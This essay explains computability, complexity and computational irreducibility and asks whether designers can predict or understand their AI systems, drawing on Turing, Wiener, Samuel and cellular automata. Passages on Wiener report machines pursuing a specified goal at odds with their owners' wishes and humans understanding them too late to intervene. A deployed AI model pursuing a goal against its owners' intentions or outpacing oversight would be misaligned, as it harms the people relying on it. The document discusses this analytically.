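# Computable in principle, computable in practice: can designers predict or reproduce what their systems decide?

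## What is the difference between computable in principle and computable in practice?

A result is computable in principle if a step-by-step procedure can produce it in a finite number of steps, however much time or memory that takes. It is computable in practice if a particular person or organisation can get it with the time, memory and equipment they have. Everything computable in practice is also computable in principle, but many results that are computable in principle need far more time or memory than any foreseeable computer could provide.

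The distinction matters for AI systems because everything a digital system does is computation. When such a system refuses a loan, moves a chess piece or writes a sentence, it carries out a finite list of elementary operations on numbers. A person with the program, the input and enough paper could carry out the same operations and reach the same decision. The input includes any random numbers the program draws and any readings it takes from the outside world. The system's designers (the people who write, train and test it and have access to its code and data) may still be unable to predict a decision, reproduce it or explain it afterwards.

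### What a person with pencil and paper could do

Logicians settled the meaning of "computable in principle" in the 1930s, before electronic computers existed, starting from the idea of an effective procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a procedure is effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, if it yields the desired result after finitely many steps, and if a human being could carry it out with only paper and pencil and without insight or ingenuity. Long division meets these conditions, but "Look for a promising move" does not, because it leaves the person to work out what is promising.

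In 1936, "computer" was a job title. Thousands of people in business, government and research worked through calculations by rote, and the British mathematician Alan Turing designed his machine that year as an idealised description of their work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) describes a Turing machine as having a finite number of internal states, an unlimited tape of cells that each hold one symbol, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. For every combination of state and symbol, a fixed table gives the symbol to write, the state to enter next, and whether the head moves one cell left, one cell right or not at all.

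The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that if an effective procedure can obtain a result, so can some Turing machine. Nobody can prove this, because "effective" is an informal notion. Emil Post, who was working on the same questions, complained in 1936 that Church had disguised a working hypothesis as a definition. The best evidence for the thesis is that several logicians started from quite different definitions of computability and all arrived at the same class of functions.

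The claim that a person could work out any program's decision by hand rests on the converse of the thesis, not on the thesis itself. The converse is easy to show, because a Turing machine can imitate an ordinary computer with some extra steps, and the machine's table is a list of exact instructions that a person can follow without thinking. Some classes of questions are undecidable, which means that no single Turing machine answers them correctly in every case. If the thesis holds, no person following rules can do so either. In 1967, Meyer and Ritchie advised caution about drawing practical conclusions from this theory. A problem that is solvable in theory may be hopeless in practice, and an algorithm may still solve a formally undecidable problem in the cases people care about.

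A function can be computable in principle but not in practice, even for small inputs. The Ackermann function, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, is defined by three short equations that anyone can apply by rote. Its value is 65,533 for the inputs 4 and 1, and has almost 20,000 digits for 4 and 2. For 4 and 3, no existing or foreseeable computer could even write out the answer in full.

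### How the cost grows

Computational complexity theory, which took shape in the 1960s, studies the resources a computation needs. Its usual measure is running time, the number of elementary steps a procedure takes as a function of its input size n. By convention, theorists use the worst case, the largest number of steps that any input of size n requires.

The number of steps grows much faster for some procedures than for others. Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. The truth-table test checks whether a logical formula holds no matter which of its component statements are true. It tries every combination of true and false, and a formula with n components has 2ⁿ of them.

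| n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

At n = 10 the difference hardly matters. At n = 100 the multiplication takes a hundred-thousandth of a second, while the truth table takes roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster can multiply numbers about 32 times as long, but can handle a truth table with only ten more components.

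Size here means the length of the input as written down, even when the input is itself a number. A binary numeral of 60 digits denotes a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* uses this fact to compare two problems about whole numbers. Euclid's algorithm determines whether two numbers share a divisor greater than 1 by repeatedly taking remainders, and it needs at most 2,000 of them for numbers of 400 decimal digits. Trial division finds the divisors of a single number by testing candidates up to its square root, which may take around 10²⁰⁰ divisions for a number of the same length. Much better factoring methods exist, but nobody knows the factors of some numbers of about this length, and all the computers now in existence would very probably fail to find them.

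### The Cobham-Edmonds thesis

Computer scientists mostly use a criterion from 1965, the Cobham-Edmonds thesis, which counts a computation as feasible if it runs in polynomial time. A running time is polynomial if it stays below a constant times some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n⁵. A problem is intractable if every procedure for solving it takes longer than polynomial time, for instance exponential time. Such a problem can be solved in principle, but the time required soon becomes impractical as n grows.

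Alan Cobham came to the idea from theory, by asking whether multiplication is harder than addition and looking for an answer that did not depend on the machine (Cook, 1983). Jack Edmonds was working on a concrete problem: how to form as many pairs as possible from a group of people, given a list of who is willing to work with whom, with nobody in two pairs. Trying all the possibilities is a finite procedure, but the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the group. Edmonds's *Paths, Trees, and Flowers* gave a procedure whose number of steps grows no faster than n⁴, where n is the number of people. In a digression on why this mattered when a finite procedure already existed, he wrote that, for practical purposes, the difference between the two kinds of growth is "often more crucial than the difference between finite and non-finite".

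One reason to draw the line at polynomial time, rather than at exactly n² or n³ steps, is stability. Simulating an ordinary computer on a Turing machine can cube the number of steps, so which problems fall within an n² limit would depend on the machine, but the cube of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Similarly, a polynomial-time procedure that calls another still runs in polynomial time. The other reason is that, according to Aaronson, polynomial time has coincided with "efficient in practice" so often that theorists became comfortable equating the two.

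Equating "feasible" with "polynomial-time" has known faults, because it ignores constants and the size of the exponent. A procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as feasible, although it could not finish on an input of size 2. One that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as infeasible, even though the formula gives barely more than 1 at n = 1,000,000. The standard reply is that such cases are rare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when a problem has a polynomial procedure, further work has brought the exponent below 7 and the constant below 1,000 in all but a few cases.

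A more serious fault of the thesis is that the worst case may never occur. Linear programming is the task of finding the best value of some quantity, such as the cost of a delivery plan, subject to a list of linear constraints. The simplex method solves it by moving from corner to corner of the solid that the constraints define. Edmonds had already called the quality of this method an outstanding open question. In 1972 mathematicians constructed cases in which versions of it take exponentially many steps, which by the thesis should have made it impractical. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that, more than fifty years later, it is still an essential part of all linear programming software. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) explains that the ellipsoid method, which is guaranteed to run in polynomial time, proved much slower in use because its typical case turned out to be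 its worst case.

Theorists have tried to explain why simplex does so well. Studies of randomly generated problems found average running times that were polynomial, but real problems do not look like the random ones. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng then proved that if slight random noise disturbs the data of any linear program, a version of simplex runs in polynomial time. Their bound illustrates the fault with large exponents. It grows with d⁵⁵n⁸⁶, where d is the number of variables and n the number of constraints. For ten of each, that comes to 10¹⁴¹, leaving out the noise. Later work lowered the bound. By 2023 Huiberts, Lee and Zhang had one that grows with d to the power 13/4 and with only a power of the logarithm of n. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, lowered the power of d to 11/4 and weakened the dependence on the noise. For the same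 small problem, again leaving out the noise, their expression comes to a few thousand. Whether noise is the right explanation remains in dispute. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* argues that the framework's limitations undermine it as an account of why the method is usually fast.

Small inputs are another exception. An exponential procedure is usable if n never exceeds 20, since 2²⁰ is only about a million. Edmonds observed that the problems anyone would ever consider have a bounded size, and he warned against letting a rigid criterion get in the way of useful algorithms. In many applications an approximate answer is good enough, and it may take little computation even when the exact answer takes a lot.

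For thousands of important problems, nobody has found a polynomial procedure or proved that none exists. Kurt Gödel raised the issue in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. Whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols is computable in principle, because one could check all 2ⁿ strings of n binary symbols, but Gödel could not rule out a method that takes only n² steps. This has become the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Nearly all specialists assume that the answer is no. So "intractable" often means intractable by every known method, and the belief that no fast method exists rests on a widely accepted but unproven conjecture.

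### Too long for any machine, too long for a person

Whether something is computable in practice depends heavily on whose resources are meant, but nobody has enough for perfect play in chess. Perfect play is computable in principle because the rules force every game to end after finitely many moves, so a player could list every possible continuation to the end and work backwards. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, a paper that laid the ground for computer chess, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, hence about 10³ possibilities for one move by each side, and a game of 40 such pairs of moves. That gives 10¹²⁰ variations. He wrote that a machine calculating one variation every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years for its first move. This is a very loose lower bound, as the division gives about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. Hsu (2025),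 in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, estimates that modern hardware with 100,000 processor cores is perhaps 10⁸ times faster than the machine Shannon imagined, which would reduce the time to about 3 × 10⁹⁸ years.

The estimate overstates the difficulty in one respect, because many variations pass through the same positions. Shannon put the number of positions at roughly 10⁴³. A machine that dealt with each position only once would still need some 3 × 10²¹ years with Hsu's speed-up, and it would need somewhere to store the results. Programmers have completed this kind of calculation only for endings with a few pieces. The lack of a shortcut puts perfect chess out of reach, rather than the number of possible games in itself. In the game of Nim, where players take matches from piles, a player can tell a won position from a lost one by writing the size of each pile in binary and checking whether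 each column contains an even number of ones. Shannon mentions that somebody had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly. He thought chess would probably never have such a rule, but he did not prove it.

Other computations, including the decisions of current AI systems, are routine for a machine but impossible by hand. Most of these systems are neural networks, which turn their input into a list of numbers and process it in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule to the sums (such as replacing negative ones with zero), and passes the results to the next layer. The weights determine the network's output for a given input, and their values are set by a training program rather than a designer. The program starts with random values, compares the network's outputs with a great many examples,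 and after each comparison adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose it uses 10¹¹ of its weights, called active parameters, to produce each token. Each active parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. A processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second does this arithmetic in two thousandths of a second. A person who performed one operation a second, without sleep or error, would need about 6,300 years for one token and more than three million years for a 500-token reply.

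This is a different kind of impossibility from the one in chess. The amount of work is large, but doubling the number of weights only doubles it. Most of the multiplications within a layer do not depend on one another, so people could share them out, and 10,000 clerks working without rest might finish a token in under eight months. That project would be absurd but conceivable, whereas no number of clerks could get through a meaningful fraction of the 10¹²⁰ variations in chess. When somebody calls a model's output impossible to work out, they could mean impossible for a person with a pencil or impossible for designers with a data centre. The designers can easily compute any single output of their model by running it.

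People can also compute some decisions that they cannot understand. Someone who finished the 6,300 years of arithmetic would have every intermediate number on paper and might still have no idea why the model produced that token.

### Predicting, reproducing and understanding

Saying that designers can or cannot "work out" a decision does not distinguish between three abilities. Predicting a decision means stating it before the system makes it. Reproducing it means getting the same decision again from the same inputs, by rerunning the system, retraining it or redoing the calculation. Understanding it means having an explanation of why the system made it that is short enough for a person to follow and use on new cases. These abilities do not always occur together, and understanding a decision does not guarantee being able to predict or reproduce it.

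Shannon describes a chess program that numbers the legal moves in a position and picks one at random. This program takes a minute to understand completely, but nobody can predict its next move with any confidence, and running it again from the same position will probably produce a different move unless someone has recorded the random number. A program that involves no randomness can also be easy to understand and hard to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Turing machine that searches through the whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For more than three centuries, mathematicians could not say whether such a search would ever end, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem and showed that it would not.

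People often reproduce a system's output without being able to explain it or predict it in advance. A clerk can get the same output from a neural network any number of times, without knowing why the network produces it, given a copy of the network, the exact input, any random numbers it used, and a machine that performs the same operations in the same order. The record of the first run lets the clerk predict the second, but only because the second is a repeat. It doesn't help the clerk predict the output for an input the network has not yet processed.

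A person can predict most of a system's decisions while knowing almost nothing about how it works. If a bank's fraud filter approves 999 of every 1,000 card payments, a shopkeeper who has never seen the program, cannot rerun it and doesn't know what it checks can predict "approved" for each payment and be right 99.9 per cent of the time. He will be wrong about every payment the filter blocks.

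## How can a program surprise the people who wrote it?

A program can surprise its author because the author knows the instructions but hasn't worked out everything they lead to. Many people find this hard to accept, reasoning that if a machine only follows orders, whoever gave the orders must know what it will do, or at least control it. People were arguing about this reasoning before the electronic computer existed. Hardly anyone has denied that machines follow orders, but they disagree about what that implies.

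### The claim that nothing comes out that nobody put in

In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage planned a mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, which he never completed. In her detailed 1843 description, Ada Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) named this "Lady Lovelace's Objection" and answered it along with eight other arguments against thinking machines.

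Lovelace was writing only about the Analytical Engine. The physicist Douglas Hartree remarked in 1949 that she had not ruled out a machine that learns. Turing agreed, and thought the Engine itself might have been able to learn, though Lovelace had no evidence of this. Its design was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learns.

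Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, made a more sweeping claim in *Science* in September 1960, in a reply to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). According to the excerpt in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it occasionally malfunctions. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are those the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

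Samuel is right that a machine's output follows from its program and its data. But that doesn't mean the people who supplied the program and the data know what the output will be, so the output can still surprise them.

### Turing's answer

Turing considered a version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect, or had done it carelessly. For example, he might assume that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit, forget the assumption, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment.

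Turing's reply is weak on its own, because a more careful person might have avoided those surprises. He expected a different objection, that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and the machine deserved no credit for it. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

Turing's better answer was that the objection rests on a fallacy to which he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone. They assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Turing granted that this assumption is often useful, but it is false, and people who make it go on to suppose that merely working out consequences has no merit.

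Elsewhere in the paper, Turing uses the task of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. This description determines the answer, yet most readers will not know it until they have tried some numbers. A program that starts at 51 and counts upwards finds the answer, 81, at the 31st attempt (8 + 1 = 9, and 9² = 81). Somebody who notices that the answer must be a perfect square has only seven candidates to try. A programmer can therefore sometimes find a shortcut and reach the answer with less work than the program, although some processes may have no shortcut, a property known as computational irreducibility.

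None of this contradicts what Lovelace wrote about the engine. Turing denies only that the programmer must already have worked out the result, not that the programmer could have done so.

### The Manchester program

Turing thought that a digital computer is, in principle, easier to predict than most things. He compared it to a wheel that clicks round through three positions, with a lever that can stop it. A short table gives the next position for every combination of present position and lever setting, and anyone who has the table, the starting position and a record of the lever settings can predict the wheel's position indefinitely. Small errors do not grow in such a machine as they do in the natural world, where the displacement of one electron might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. The computer then running at Manchester had about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so nobody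 could have written out its table, but its program and the contents of its store served the same purpose in far less space.

A program is much harder to predict from its outputs alone. Turing set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict its reply to an untried number.

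There are about 10¹⁶ such numbers, so tabulating every reply at two seconds each would take roughly 630 million years. Turing suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time for discovering the laws of such a machine by observation, but a thousand years of continuous questioning would cover only about one number in every 630,000. An observer does not always need the full table. If the program merely doubled its input, a handful of replies would be enough to work out the rule. Turing did not say what his program computed, and he issued his challenge without proving that no one could meet it.

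Alan Turing was answering the argument that humans cannot be machines because nobody has found laws that govern everything people do. He had written a program that followed a short, exact set of rules, and he was confident that observers would not find them. He also noted that observers cannot normally tell whether a machine contains a random element, because a program that takes its choices from the digits of π can look the same.

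Turing's challenge, though, was to observers who saw only the program's replies. He had the code and could work out the reply to any input by running the program or, more slowly, by hand. The Manchester program is therefore no evidence that designers cannot predict their own systems. It does suggest that a record of past outputs may reveal little about the next one. Designers face the same problem when they cannot make sense of a system's code or weights and so judge it by its behaviour.

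### What the teacher of a learning machine knows

Turing expected designers to be in that position once they began to teach machines instead of programming every detail. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that at this rate some sixty people might need fifty years to program a machine that could pass for a person in conversation. As a quicker way, he proposed writing a simple "child" program and educating it, partly by reward and punishment. He had already taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

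Turing explained how a machine can learn even though its rules describe everything it will ever do. In his account, learning changes only less basic rules, which hold for a time, while the basic rules stay the same. In a modern neural network, the training program corresponds to the fixed rules, and learning changes the weights.

Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what happens inside it, even if the teacher could predict some of its behaviour. In ordinary computing, the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, and Turing found even that a struggle. He thought this made Lovelace's dictum that the machine does what we *know how* to order it to perform look strange. The teacher knows how to order the machine to learn, but may have no idea how to order it to do what it has learned.

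### Wiener's argument about time

Turing had shown that designers may not know what their machine will do. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the article to which Samuel replied, Wiener (1960) asked what happens if they find out too late. He rejected outright the assumption that machines cannot be original. People often expressed this assumption, he wrote, by saying that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put in, and they took this to guarantee that humans could step in at any time and change what the machine was doing.

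He conceded that, in principle, we may well be able to understand the behaviour of any machine we can build eventually. But understanding it may take as long as running it, or even years or generations. Within their range, machines work far faster than people, even when they are no more intelligent, so a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so. Preventing a disaster requires understanding what is happening while there is still time to act. Human criticism of the machine may therefore have no effect until long after it has ceased to matter.

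An off switch does not solve this problem, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. He concluded that our understanding of our machines should develop in step with their performance if it is to be useful.

One of his examples shows that the speed of the machine is not really essential. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner, who learns from a mountain of unsaleable bottles that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This happens slowly enough that a monthly stock report would have saved him. The danger depends on whether people can notice and understand the harm before it becomes irreversible. Requiring a person to review automated decisions helps only if the reviewer can do so in time.

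### The checkers programs

Wiener's evidence that machines can surpass their makers came from checkers (draughts). The simplest programs he described give fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, add up a score for each legal move and play the highest-scoring move. Human opponents find such play rigid. A learning program periodically reviews past games, works out which weights would have fitted the games won as opposed to those lost, and then uses those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs were markedly better than the people who had programmed them. He concluded that they had escaped from their makers' "completely effective control".

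The best-known of these programs was Samuel's checkers program. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book on cybernetics and religion, Wiener cited it and asked whether any creator can play a significant game against his own creature, when the creature seems to derive all its possibilities from him. Samuel's program suggests that a creator can play such a game and may lose it.

It is less clear how badly Samuel lost. In February 1964 Wiener told *U.S. News & World Report*, in the interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the machine had systematically beaten its inventor "until he learned a little more about checkers". That October, the journalist Gilbert Burck reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* that the program now beat Samuel consistently. Neither account gives scores. Wiener also admitted that the learning programs were clumsy in the endgame, because most of them used the same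 strategy throughout the game.

Samuel kept control of his checkers program even when it beat him. He could switch it off or alter it between games, and a lost game did no harm. The programs are good evidence that a machine can find moves its author would not have found, but not that anyone was ever too late to prevent a disaster.

Samuel's explanation of why his program beat him nevertheless supports Wiener's argument. He had given the program two routines, one for remembering past positions and their outcomes and one for improving how it evaluated positions. According to Burck, he insisted that it used no information or technique beyond human reach. It won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Samuel meant this as reassurance that the computer was not superior to man. But a person who needs years to repeat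 the analysis behind one move will finish long after the game is over, which was Wiener's worry. Samuel's estimate is for a full check, though, and a strong player might judge the move well enough without one.

### Whose intentions?

Wiener thought that learning programs showed originality, both in their tactics and in the weights they arrived at, while Samuel insisted that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody has put in. Their disagreement is partly about words, since a move can follow strictly from the program and the data and still be new to everyone who supplied them. Wiener's point about time holds even if Samuel's maxim is true, because people may not understand the output soon enough to act on it. Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977) quotes an unnamed researcher who had no doubt that computers do only what their programs tell them, but added that this "supports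 none of the implications that are commonly drawn from it". The researcher argued that a programmer who can write general rules for learning cannot necessarily foresee where they will lead after millions of operations and contact with the outside world.

Samuel's remark about intentions goes further than the maxim and is harder to assess. Suppose that after many games a checkers program gives more weight to mobility than to captures. Samuel wrote the rules that produced this preference, so by his definition it is a subsidiary intention of his. Yet he did not choose it, might not know about it, and might think it a mistake if he did. People can ordinarily say what they intend when asked. If "intention" covers everything that follows from a programmer's rules, then Samuel's claim is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about what the programmer had in mind. The weights also depend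 on the games in the record, so opponents who never meant to design anything helped determine them.

Samuel could print the weights and see which factor each one belonged to. In a large neural network, training sets billions of weights that have no such labels, using examples that people mostly produced for other purposes. The designers intend the training goal and choose the data, but the tendencies that emerge may surprise them.

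Samuel told Burck that people would stay on top as machines improved, because it takes a higher order of understanding to instruct a machine to be intelligent than to be intelligent oneself. He acknowledged one apparent exception: a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of its makers. Researchers were already experimenting with devices such as the Perceptron, which learned to recognise letters by strengthening its connections after successful responses. But Samuel thought the chance of reproducing the brain's connections was about as small as the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night.

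His estimate was about copying the brain, which the designers of today's neural networks did not need to do. They specify how the weights should change in response to errors, and can get a system that performs a task without first understanding how to perform it themselves. Samuel's argument from understanding fails for such systems, even though everything they do still follows from their program and data.

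Part of Samuel's position still holds. A surprising output is no sign that the machine has a will of its own, because the program, the data and the input are enough to explain it. Samuel also wanted to keep the blame on people. Commenting on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". People choose the goal and the data and decide to use the system, and they can be responsible for those choices even if they didn't foresee the result.

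Programmers may state a goal explicitly without stating what they want. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory wanted to make money, but the program's goal was to make bottles. Wiener's more serious example was a machine that learns from war games when to launch a nuclear attack. He warned that if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even though the nation does not survive. Samuel wrote that a machine's apparent intentions are those of the programmer, "as specified in advance". In both of Wiener's examples, the machine pursues the specified goal, and the harm comes from the difference between that goal and what its owners wanted.

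## Can a system be predicted faster than by running it?

Some systems can be predicted faster than by running them, as with Turing's puzzle about a number and its digits. For other programs, the only known way to learn the result is to carry out all the steps. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with substantially less work than running it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced this idea in the 1980s while studying cellular automata, which are programs simple enough to run on squared paper.

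### Two rules that differ in one entry

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells with a rule for producing the next row. The colour of each new cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so a rule is a list of eight entries, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Here are two of them, with 1 for black and 0 for white:

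| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell, rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New cell, rule 158 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The entries, read as a binary number, give each rule its name (00011110 is 30). The two rules differ only in what they put below three black cells. Starting from a single black cell on a white background, they produce these rows:

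| Row | Rule 30 | Rule 158 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 11001 | 11101 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1110011 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 111011101 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 11100110011 |

For example, the middle cell of row 2 lies below 111, so it is white under rule 30 and black under rule 158.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) give a formula for the rows of rule 158 in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. Every even row is the block 1110 repeated, with a final 1, and every odd row is 111 followed by repetitions of 0011. Row 1,000,000 is therefore 1110 written 500,000 times and then a 1. Writing that row from the formula means filling in about two million cells, while working down to it row by row takes about a trillion updates, since reaching row n takes about n².

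Nobody has found a formula like this for rule 30. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram offered $30,000 in 2019 for answers to three questions about its centre column. He asked whether the column ever starts to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes at least on the order of n steps. The first billion cells do not repeat, and 500,025,038 of them are black. Wolfram had tried statistical tests and neural networks but found no way to predict the column. He strongly suspected that rule 30 is irreducible but had no proof.

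The difficulty of predicting rule 30 isn't apparent from its arithmetic. If p, q and r are the three cells above, the new cell is the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. Without the term qr, this is rule 150, which has an easy shortcut. If the rows are numbered from 1, a cell in the column next to the centre is black when its row number in binary ends in an odd number of zeros, and white when that number is even. One million in binary has 20 digits, the last six of which are zeros, so the cell in that row is white.

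### What would it mean to have no shortcut?

Much of theoretical physics consists of methods for finding where a system will end up without following every step. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) argued that such methods work only if they use more sophisticated computations than the system itself can perform. No system can perform more sophisticated computations than a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer, so he concluded that there is no general shortcut for predicting one. He suggested that most physical questions might also have no general shortcut. For the cellular automata that produce random-looking patterns, he wrote only that most "are expected to be" irreducible, meaning that they have no such shortcut.

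Testing such claims requires an exact definition, which Zwirn and Delahaye tried to supply. They began with two candidate requirements. The first is that nobody can compute row n in fewer steps than the fastest row-by-row run, but this alone leaves out the idea that the intermediate steps are unavoidable. The second is that nobody can compute row n without first computing all the rows before it. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a program could keep a slightly altered version of each row and correct only the last one. It would avoid computing the original rows without having found a shortcut.

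Their definition makes allowance for near-copies. A program counts as an approximation of the row-by-row run if it meets two conditions on its way to row n:

- It writes down a piece of data for each earlier row, in order.
- A single fixed procedure can turn each piece into the row itself, in much less time than the run spends on an average row.

An automaton is irreducible if every program that can compute row n, for any n, is an approximation in this sense.

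Zwirn and Delahaye then prove that no program can compute the nth row of an irreducible automaton more than a constant factor faster than the fastest row-by-row run. By the definition of irreducibility, any program that computes the nth row passes through data for all the earlier rows. One can therefore modify it to convert that data into the rows and write each one out as it goes, which adds very little time. The modified program is itself a row-by-row run, so it takes at least as long as the fastest one, and the original program can be only slightly faster.

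They had also considered judging irreducibility by the complexity of each individual state, but rejected the idea because some processes only output yes or no. A loan refusal is a simple output, even if the bank's system needed a trillion steps to reach it. The definition concerns methods that work for every n, because for any one case, somebody who already has the answer can write a program that just prints it.

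*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) refines the definition of irreducibility and cites work by Reisinger and colleagues suggesting that whether a problem is irreducible depends on how one represents it.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Some computational work is irreducible. The time hierarchy theorem, a standard result of complexity theory, shows that computers can solve more problems if they have somewhat more time. For inputs of length n, some problems can be solved by a two-tape Turing machine in about n² log² n steps, but not by any such machine in a fixed multiple of n² steps. When n is a million, the extra factor of log² n is about 400, using base-2 logarithms.

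The proof constructs a contrary program. It takes the text of another program as input, runs that program on that same text for a limited number of steps, and gives the opposite answer. No program that finishes within the limit can match the contrary program on every input, because the two give different answers when the input is that program's own text. The contrary program needs slightly more time than the limit because simulating another program adds overhead.

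Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that a universal machine cannot be sped up by more than a factor of about log² n. So no general method can produce every program's result much sooner than running the program would. One can still gain a constant factor by redesigning a Turing machine to take, say, a tenth of the steps, apart from the time to read its input. A particular program may also have its own shortcut, as rule 158 does.

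The theorem does not establish whether any given system is irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye list several unproven candidates, including rule 30, rule 110, the nth prime number and the powers of 2 written in decimal. Twelve years later, *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still describes rule 110 as a case nobody has rigorously settled. The powers of 2 look like a poor candidate, because repeated squaring computes 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ in about 20 squarings and a few doublings instead of a million doublings. Wolfram makes the same point about powers of 3, whose digits in base 6 form a complicated pattern that a cellular automaton can generate.

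People have sometimes wrongly assumed that a computation has no shortcut. According to Wolfram, mathematicians assumed until the 1990s that computing the nth digit of π required computing all the earlier digits, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a method that skips them. His method still takes at least on the order of n steps, so skipping the intermediate results does not always save much work.

Experts even disagree about whether rule 110 has been proven irreducible. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, call it the only elementary automaton known to be irreducible, because Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. This is good evidence against a large general shortcut that works for every starting row. Zwirn and Delahaye, however,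 ask what happens when the automaton starts from a single black cell. Wolfram points out in his prize announcement that universality does not answer that question.

On the Wolfram Science website, Wolfram writes that he suspects human trains of thought are often irreducible. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, goes further and claims to prove that every autonomous system can perform irreducible computations. His definition requires the shortest program that turns the input into the output to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process's own program turns the input into the output, and its length stays the same however long it runs. No fixed program with long enough runs can meet the definition, so the claimed proof gives no evidence about AI agents.

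### Exact outputs and broad features

Israeli and Goldenfeld's main point in 2004 was that irreducibility matters less than it seems to. Physicists usually want a coarser description of a system than its exact state, and that description may have a shortcut even if the exact one does not.

To test this, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks of N and replaced each block with a single coarse cell, using a fixed method to assign its colour. They looked for a new rule to govern the coarse cells. Running the original rule for N steps and then converting to coarse cells must always give the same result as converting first and then running the new rule for one step.

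Rule 146 produces a random-looking pattern, but it has a simple coarse description. Each group of three cells becomes one coarse cell, which is black only if all three are black. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black. A stretch of ten black coarse cells therefore shrinks to eight, then six, and disappears after five coarse steps, or 15 steps of the original. One can predict the decay of large black regions in this way without knowing the fine detail around them.

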